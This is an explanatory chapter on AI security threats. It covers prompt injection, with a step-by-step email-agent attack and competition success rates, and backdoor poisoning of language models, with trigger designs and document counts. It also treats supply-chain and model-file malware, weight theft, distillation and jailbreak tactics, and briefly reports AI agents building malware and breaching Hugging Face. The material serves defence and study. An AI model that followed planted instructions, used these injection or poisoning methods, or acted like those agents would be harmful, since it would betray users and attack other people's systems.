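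In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign. A research model classified it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving car. Commercial systems have proved harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested published attacks on cars on the market. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function, but the overall success rate was much lower. A likely reason is that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attack that hides a sign then has to work in every frame, although the same memory could help an attacker make the car detect a sign that isn't there.

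The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary models classify almost no images correctly under attacks limited to 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised accuracy under these attacks to about 74%, compared with 94% on unaltered images. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at around 90%, because some of the altered images no longer fit their original label.

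So after a decade of research, the best model still failed on about a quarter of the images in an easy task. The 74% applies only to changes within the limit, which a patch is designed to exceed. An engineer should expect that a determined attacker can fool a standalone vision model, even if fooling a whole car takes much more work.

### How planted text changes what a language model does

An attacker can carry out prompt injection by writing text, without calculating anything. As in the support desk example, the model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The surrounding software marks where each part begins, and training teaches the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and to treat outside content as information. But nothing enforces this ranking. All the tokens pass through the same weights, and any of them can affect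 the output.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls an injection direct when a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect when the instructions sit in third-party content. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe an indirect attack on an assistant that reads email:

1. The attacker sends the victim a fake marketing email. Its text includes an instruction to mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and to leave it out of any summary.
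2. The victim asks the assistant to check for urgent emails.
3. The software fetches the emails and adds their text to the prompt.
4. The model generates its next step from the whole sequence. The attacker's sentences resemble instructions that the model learned to follow in training, so they can make it more likely to produce a command that marks the deadline email as read.
5. The software carries out that command like any other, and the model writes a normal-looking summary that omits the deadline.

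The attacker never logs in to anything, and the victim sees no sign of the attack in the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. The amount of harm depends on the agent's permissions.

Many successful injections imitate the parts of a prompt that carry authority. Dziemian and colleagues sorted attacks into 27 strategies and found that the most effective was fake reasoning, text written as the model's own thoughts. Claude and GPT models were also especially susceptible to fake versions of the markers that separate the parts of a prompt. One attack template combined a claim that the model was in a simulation with a fake control panel. With minor wording changes, it worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

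*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers and traces every attack on agents' use of tools to one cause, "principal trust inversion". In the email example, the assistant treats a stranger's text as having the user's authority.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases once had a very similar problem. Suppose a customer types a name into the support desk's website, and the site finds the customer's orders by pasting that name into a command in SQL, the language many databases use. An attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the name, and then add more SQL. The database cannot distinguish the attacker's SQL from the programmer's, so it runs both.

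Parameterised queries largely fixed SQL injection wherever programmers used them. The website first sends the database a command with an empty slot for the name. The database works out the structure of the command before putting the name in the slot, so it treats whatever an attacker types as a name to look up.

A language model has no separate step for determining its task before it reads the data. Developers can put outside content in a marked section, but the model interprets the marks with the same weights it uses for everything else. Meta trained SecAlign-70B to ignore instructions in a section reserved for untrusted data. Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless group it with the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), which were generally less robust than the leading closed models.

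A strict separation would also make the model less useful, because an assistant has to act on some of what it reads, such as the support desk's tickets. A user may well ask it to carry out the requests in a colleague's email. Nobody has found a way to guarantee separation inside the model, but engineers can still enforce it in the surrounding software, for example by restricting what the model may do after reading untrusted text.

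### What people achieved in a public competition

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Over about three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models released in 2025 or earlier. The models acted as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. A program checked for the action, and a language model judged whether the answer showed any sign of it.

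Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attempts include many trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. At least one attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they could influence only one piece of content and could not follow up after the agent responded. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

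Successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, were also the most effective against other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the strongest model may therefore need little extra work to beat a backup from another company.

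### Success rates for 2026 models

Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It also turns successful attacks into a benchmark that developers use to test new models. The figures below are estimates of how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios. Anthropic reported the figures for the Claude and Gemini models, and OpenAI reported those for the GPT models.

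| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Small differences in this table mean little because the two companies used slightly different sets of attacks, 1,804 for Anthropic and 1,810 for OpenAI. Anthropic also switched off its safeguards against prompt injection, while OpenAI tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. Still, most of the other developers' models in Anthropic's comparison scored between 24% and 53%, so the choice of model matters.

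OpenAI's own test produced a much lower figure, with GPT-6 Astra failing on 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to write a prompt, observe the response and try again. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the test may favour them. Direct attacks are easier to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of them, and notes that such percentages do not give the probability of a real breach.

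Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 show how much the result depends on the attacker. The figures below all come from tests run without Anthropic's injection probes, which check a tool's results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Agent's task | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating a computer | Program tuned on the test scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
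| Browsing the web | Stored attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |
| Coding | Program trained on the test scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger version of that program | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

The two coding rows use the same scenarios. The stronger attacker had trained for longer on more varied attacks, and its success rate was six times as high. Anthropic considers this test much more favourable to the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker would not know the target's setup so well and might attract attention with repeated attempts. The probes cut the stronger attacker's rate to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

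An average success rate can also hide which tasks are most vulnerable. In the first coding test, the average was 9.26%, but nine scenarios had no successes. If every attempt had had an independent 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each scenario would almost certainly have produced at least one success in all of them. The successes were instead concentrated in the other scenarios, and an engineer needs to know which kinds of task those involved.

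Every successful attack in the stronger coding test came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs a classifier that checks requests to Fable 5.1 for signs of misuse in cyberattacks and passes suspicious ones to the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The safeguard against misuse thus exposed the system to another kind of attack. However, the classifier did not divide the requests at random, so the ones Fable 5.1 answered may have been easier to resist.

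A low rate may also mean that the attacker was weak. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that earlier programs that learned to attack through trial and error found no successful attacks against leading models, so they had nothing to learn from. It aims to train an attacker that overcomes this problem. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had successfully attacked.

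Such results are hard to compare because the tests differ in their attackers, tasks and safeguards at once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this by testing 14 models with adaptive attacks and isolating one variable at a time. A buyer could ask for a smaller version in which one attacker tests each candidate model in the same product.

### Injection by real attackers

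People already plant instructions for AI systems in real-world documents. Some job applicants hide them in white text on their CVs to influence screening software. Thousands of web pages also contain injected instructions, though many are copies of a few templates.

Some of the attempts are clearly criminal. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. In *Adversarial deception* (2026), Cloudflare describes scripts found on its network in March 2026 that contained instructions meant to mislead the AI that checks for malicious code. The second case is worrying because an AI used in a detection system has to read material written by attackers.

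Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing injection tools aimed at agents. Such tools could let less skilled people carry out these attacks, as attack kits have done for attacks on conventional software.

Hidden text on a website proves that somebody tried to get agents to pay, but it doesn't prove that any agent did. Much of the reporting also comes from companies that sell protection against such attacks. However, successful attacks may be underreported, because victims have little reason to investigate when an injection leaves no trace in the agent's answer.

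### Whether training can make injection rare

The case for training rests on how fast attack success rates have fallen. On OpenAI's own test, the failure rate dropped from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for GPT-6 Astra. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results, reports that single attempts against agents that operate a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI believes today's models can help make future ones safer by acting as automated attackers, since a better attacker produces better training material. If attack success rates keep falling, injection might become too unreliable for most criminals to bother with.

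The improvement does not come automatically with more capable models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak, statistically insignificant relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to injection. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

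Training can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but it doesn't rule this out. Developers train against the attacks they can find, so an attacker needs only one they missed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call for building defences into the whole system as well as improving training. They also note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences once reported to have stopped every attack.

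Both views can be right because they apply to different attackers. Someone who sends the same email to thousands of strangers depends on the average success rate. If that rate falls by a factor of 18, as it did in OpenAI's test, the attacker has to reach 18 times as many people for the same return, which may make the scheme unprofitable.

An attacker who wants a particular company's data can practise in private on the public model the company uses, then send only an attack that has already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. That figure is a better guide to a rehearsed attack than the 0.5% average for Claude Opus 4.5, although a real product's instructions and safeguards might lower the success rate. An engineer can therefore count on training to reduce the number of casual attacks that succeed,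 but should assume that a careful attacker will sometimes succeed.

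## Poisoned training data, compromised parts and stolen models

An attacker who uses prompt injection has to get the right text to a model at the right moment, but one who alters the model itself, or the software that loads it, can affect every product that uses the altered version. Models are also worth stealing, because the thief avoids the cost of training one.

Suppose the support desk's company fine-tunes its assistant, meaning it trains an existing model further on the company's old tickets and the replies to them. The table follows that model from the first data collection to everyday use.

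| Stage | What an attacker could change | What an attacker could take |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages that the original developer copies | Private documents meant for training |
| Training | The training software, or the data on its way in | Unfinished weights and the methods behind them |
| Fine-tuning | The tickets and replies that serve as examples | Customers' details in those examples |
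| Distribution | The model file, or the packages that load it | Passwords on the machines that install it |
| Storage | The weights on the server | A complete copy of the weights |
| Use | The text that the model reads | An imitation of the model, or text it has memorised |

The company's data flow diagram covered only the running system. Over its life cycle, a model also depends on the web, the contractors who write training examples, the download sites and the servers that build its software. A company that leaves these out of its threat model trusts whatever they supply.

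### How a few documents can plant a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when it encounters a chosen trigger. Attackers can plant one by poisoning the training data. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that developers mostly copy from the web. If some documents contain an odd string of characters followed by nonsense, the model learns to produce nonsense after that string, but users who never type the string won't notice. The rest of the training text hardly ever contains the string, so it probably does little to correct this behaviour.

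Researchers used to measure the size of poisoning attacks as a percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large model's data is a lot of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

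The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. The rest, which were all from the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens.

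They then had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token).

Perplexity rises as text becomes harder to predict, and a rise of more than 50 meant the output had noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the largest model. If the attack had required the same share in both models, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to poison the largest. Developers therefore cannot count on a bigger training set to dilute the poison, and a bigger set also gives attackers more places to plant it.

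The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests, but added examples in which it complied when a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar result for a backdoor that makes an agent secretly use a tool. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never appeared with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The poisoned examples also could not outnumber the clean ones, or the agent would misbehave without the trigger and reveal the attack.

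### From gibberish to harmful commands

Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish because they could measure this behaviour during pretraining. Gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't steal anything. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and left open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model, which is much larger than 13 billion parameters, to steal data.

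A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harmful behaviour across the whole training process. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can change what the command does at any time by rewriting the script.

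They tried two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary file path | Rare string |
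|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success, but it produces high figures. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of working, about 93% of prompts would count as successes.

The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing. One document, a note about a software change, mentioned that a certain file path now triggers the command. Such statements worked much better than sample conversations showing an agent obeying the trigger. With the file path, those conversations reached only 3.2% in the largest model. The statements are also harder to filter out, because they lack the distinctive layout of a conversation.

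This attack needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish attack did. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. That figure is rough, because it comes from a single training run, and a run with 50,000 documents produced the command slightly less often. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the trigger. Hu and colleagues did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

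### Getting poison into the training data

An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, 3.4% had comments. About 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived filters for language and quality:

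0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Most of those pages have no comments, so an attacker who skipped them would need only about 6,300 comments. Planting the 500,000 documents of the stronger attack would take almost 13 million comments. These figures are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues replaced existing comments in saved pages and so did not account for comments that a spam filter or moderator would delete.

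Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. The 250-document attack might therefore fail against such a developer, but poison written as ordinary prose could survive the rewriting.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Evidence conflicts on whether further training removes the effects of poisoning. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, the backdoor triggered by a file path worked on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival.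 Instruction training removed more of this preference in larger models, leaving less than 15% of the effect in a model with 709 million parameters.

One possible explanation is that clean training removes a backdoor only when it covers the same kind of behaviour as the backdoor. The backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* made the model answer harmful requests, and preference training taught it to refuse them. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' clean data contradicted the false rule about file paths.

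Ordinary acceptance tests would not have revealed that backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and never produced the command on a standard set of command-line tasks. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the attack has to end in a command, whatever the trigger.

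### The software around the model

A product that uses a model also depends on dozens of ordinary software packages. For example, LiteLLM is a widely used program that passes an application's requests to models from different companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main download site for Python packages. The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). They searched a victim's machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other login keys, and sent what they found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* explains that one version ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

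LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in the build pipeline that automatically tests and publishes its software. OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that a compromised copy of Trivy exposed a key for publishing packages. Boost Security regards the exact route as unconfirmed, but in either account the attackers got in through Trivy.

Anyone who can change a product's build pipeline can change the product, so engineers should include the pipeline in the product's security boundary and protect it at least as well as the product itself. LiteLLM's public source code was clean, so a customer who inspected every line would have found nothing wrong. The attackers used publishing access, which the build pipeline and a few maintainers had.

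Customers who had pinned LiteLLM to an exact older version were safe. Those whose software automatically fetched the latest version could receive the malicious one, even if they had LiteLLM only because another package required it. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, although estimates vary considerably.

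LiteLLM then rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and stronger checks, but attackers compromised it again in October. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that they used stolen access tokens for GitHub, where developers store and review code, to push and approve malicious packages. An approval step gives little protection if the same attacker can submit and approve a change. The October attack also reached Docker, which distributes software in ready-to-run packages. Customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image had escaped the March attack.

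### Model files and add-ons that run code

Some model file formats can run code as soon as a program loads them, though the files may look like plain data. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that appeared in November on Hugging Face, a major site for sharing models. Its configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python code. If the user had allowed code from the model's publisher, that code ran before the program read any weights. An AI agent had built the fake model and tested it on its own machine, where the malware stole the agent's keys and published them. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and the security company JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no sign of any other victim.

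Safer formats can still carry an attack. Many people who run models on their own computers use GGUF files, which contain a chat template that lays out the text of every prompt. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of such files. The attacker later changed the template so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. Someone who had checked only the original template would have missed it.

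Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, about one in 650,000. They had 2,428 downloads, but a download infects nobody until someone or something runs the malicious command. The count of five could be too low, because a scan finds only the tricks it was built to detect. Düzgün also offers a tool for detecting such files.

Attackers can also target the download site. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its production infrastructure (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*). An attacker with enough control over such a site could replace a trusted model with a malicious one under the same name. Customers can guard against this by recording a file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does. A matching hash shows that the file is the same as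 before, but not that it was safe to begin with.

Marketplaces for agent add-ons raise the same problem. An add-on, such as a calendar connector, may run a stranger's code and give the agent new tools. Chu warns that an agent cannot tell a malicious tool provider from a legitimate one. The company that installs the add-on has to check the provider, as it would any other supplier.

### Counting vulnerabilities in AI products

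In *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 2,130 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in AI-related products in 2025, 34.6% more than in 2024. Vulnerabilities of all kinds rose by 17.9%. Of the AI-related vulnerabilities, 95 were in servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. The researchers work for Trend Micro, which sells security products and benefits if customers see AI as a growing danger.

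Their definition of AI-related is broad. Just over half of the 6,086 vulnerabilities they counted from 2018 to 2025 concern graphics chips and similar hardware, including the drivers and other software that run them. They selected the entries using a keyword search and a language model. They describe nearly half of the vulnerabilities with severity scores as high or critical, but 46% of all the entries have no score.

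The count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. It jumped in 2021 largely because of an audit of one product, Google's TensorFlow, so a rise in disclosures may reflect better inspection as well as worse software. Such lists also record flaws in particular programs, so they would not normally include a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned text.

### Stealing a model's weights

Weights attract thieves because they contain most of what a developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model is cheap by comparison, and the developer cannot monitor how the stolen copy is used or block harmful requests to it.

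RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights or help someone do so, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. It sorts attackers into five classes, comparable to the Defense Science Board's tiers, and defines a matching security level for each.

| Level | Attackers the system should probably stop | Some of the measures RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and a log of access to sensitive assets |
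| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
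| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on an isolated network, except for production use; eight independent layers |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, though some of the measures differ.

Limiting a server's outgoing data slows theft because model weights are large. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and its server can send only 1 megabyte a second, copying the weights takes about 23 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Text answers need far less capacity. However, some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be ineffective and seriously disrupt legitimate work.

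The experts largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about what would stop a state. Some thought the Level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The upper levels are therefore informed judgements that have not been tested. RAND concluded in 2024 that Level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require government help.

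Laboratories don't publicly state which level they meet, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker adds that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Doing so falls short of a basic Level 2 measure. Without a published level and an outside check, customers and governments cannot tell which attackers a laboratory is prepared for.

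*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls for reaching Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Protecting the weights, even perfectly, would not protect the developer's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a person can give away some of these methods in a short conversation, and proposes five separate levels for protecting them.

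### Copying a model through its answers

A customer may be able to copy a model using only ordinary queries. Suppose a lender's model calculates a score as 3 × income + 2 × savings + 10, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. A customer who enters 0 for both gets 10. Entering 1 for income and 0 for savings gives 13, and entering 0 for income and 1 for savings gives 12, so three queries reveal the formula. A linear model with n weights and a constant takes n + 1 queries.

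Language models have billions of weights and no such simple formula, so extracting their exact weights is much harder. An attacker can instead use distillation, which means training another model on many of the original's answers. The copy may be good enough to sell even though its weights are different.

RAND includes both methods in its list, though most of its experts agreed that their feasibility was very uncertain. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't help, because the attacker needs only the service's answers. At Level 3, RAND recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, but an attacker can open many accounts.

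### Recovering training data

A model can memorise parts of its training text, especially passages that appear many times. An attacker who knows the beginning of a passage can ask the model to continue it and may get the rest word for word. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted also depends on memorisation, because the agent has to reproduce the attacker's web address exactly.

An attacker may also want to know whether a particular record was in the training data. Training raises the probability the model assigns to those records, so an unusually high probability suggests that the record was included. This is weak evidence on its own, because common phrases get high probabilities anyway. Learning that a record was included could still do harm, for example by revealing a patient's diagnosis if every record in the training set came from patients with the same disease.

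Fine-tuning the support desk's assistant on old tickets creates a new way for addresses to leak. The assistant may memorise a customer's address and repeat it to someone else without querying the database, so limiting each query to the customer who filed the ticket would not prevent the leak. Deleting the customer's record would not remove the address from the model's weights either. The company can largely avoid the problem by replacing names and addresses in the tickets with codes before training.

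## Misuse of AI by its users, and what AI gives attackers

Misuse occurs when a user with legitimate access uses a working system to cause harm. For example, a fraudster with a paid chatbot account can ask for persuasive emails and get them, without stealing the model or breaking in. A permission check does not prevent this, because the fraudster is entitled to ask the chatbot for emails. The victims are often neither the provider nor its customers, so a threat model that covers only the provider's own assets would omit them.

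### Writing misuse into the requirements

Engineers often specify what a system should do through use cases, which describe how someone uses the system to reach a goal, such as a customer filing a ticket. McDermott and Fox, in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, adapted the technique in 1999 for developers who were not security specialists. Their abuse case describes a complete interaction that harms the system, one of the actors or another stakeholder.

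Sindre and Opdahl extended use cases in a similar way in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*. RIT's lecture slides, *Misuse Cases*, illustrate their notation with a car. The driver's goal, "drive the car", appears in an ordinary bubble, and the thief's goal, "steal the car", in one with inverted colours. An arrow labelled "threatens" joins the two. The slides compare the analysis to chess. Designers add a lock, ask how the thief would get round it, and then plan the next countermeasure.

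Writers use "abuse case" and "misuse case" inconsistently. Van Deursen and Cannegieter use "abuse case" for outsiders and "misuse case" for legitimate users, but the car thief in the slides is an outsider. Stating the actor's access in each case is safer than relying on the label.

A misuse case for a general-purpose assistant might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A fraudster with an ordinary paid account and little technical skill |
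| Harmful goal | Get a company's employees to give away their passwords |
| Legitimate use it resembles | A security team writes fake phishing emails to train its own staff |
| Step 1 | The fraudster asks for a summary of public information about the employees |
| Step 2 | The fraudster claims to be planning a training exercise and asks for an email that imitates the company's IT department |
| Step 3 | The fraudster asks for 30 versions, each addressed to a named employee |
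| Step 4 | The fraudster sends the emails from another service |
| Countermeasure | Before step 3, the provider confirms that the account belongs to the company's security team |

The fraudster might next request the 30 emails through 30 accounts, and the provider might respond by looking for accounts that share payment details. Nothing in the assistant can stop step 4, because it happens elsewhere. The targeted company can protect itself by requiring a second proof of identity at login, so some countermeasures to the misuse of one system belong in another.

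### Jailbreaks and requests with two uses

In a jailbreak, a user gets round a model's training to refuse some requests. Because the user is the attacker, they will not report a suspicious answer. Common approaches are to invent an innocent purpose, disguise the request, or split a harmful task into parts that look harmless. These can work because the model learned to refuse from examples, and a new request may not resemble them. Repeating a refused request sometimes works too. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the testers got past the model's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

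Even a model that followed its rules perfectly would need the right rules, and these are hard to write for dual-use requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. A program's maintainer might routinely ask a model to "find a flaw in this program and prove that an attack on it works," but an attacker could make the same request in the same words. Whether the request is dangerous depends on who owns the program and what the user does next, and the model can observe neither.

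A classifier that looks for suspicious requests has the same difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 100,000 requests about software flaws are malicious, and the classifier catches 95% of those but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It then stops 95 malicious requests and 1,998 honest ones, or about 21 honest requests for each malicious one. The same problem arises with any rare kind of misuse. A stricter classifier would block more of the people who repair software.

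One alternative is to give doubtful requests a weaker answer, so that honest users still get some help. Anthropic does this by passing suspicious requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model. Another alternative is to check who is asking. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, only to selected defenders through a programme named Project Glasswing. But checking users gives attackers a new target. Within three weeks of the announcement, The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* (2026) reported that people without permission had gained access to the model.

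### How well current safeguards work

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. None of this is possible for copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers. Refusal training remains in the weights, but AISI notes that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, compares GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Claude models. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product against its own, and the tests give little evidence of how Claude's safeguards would hold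 up against a patient expert using better techniques.

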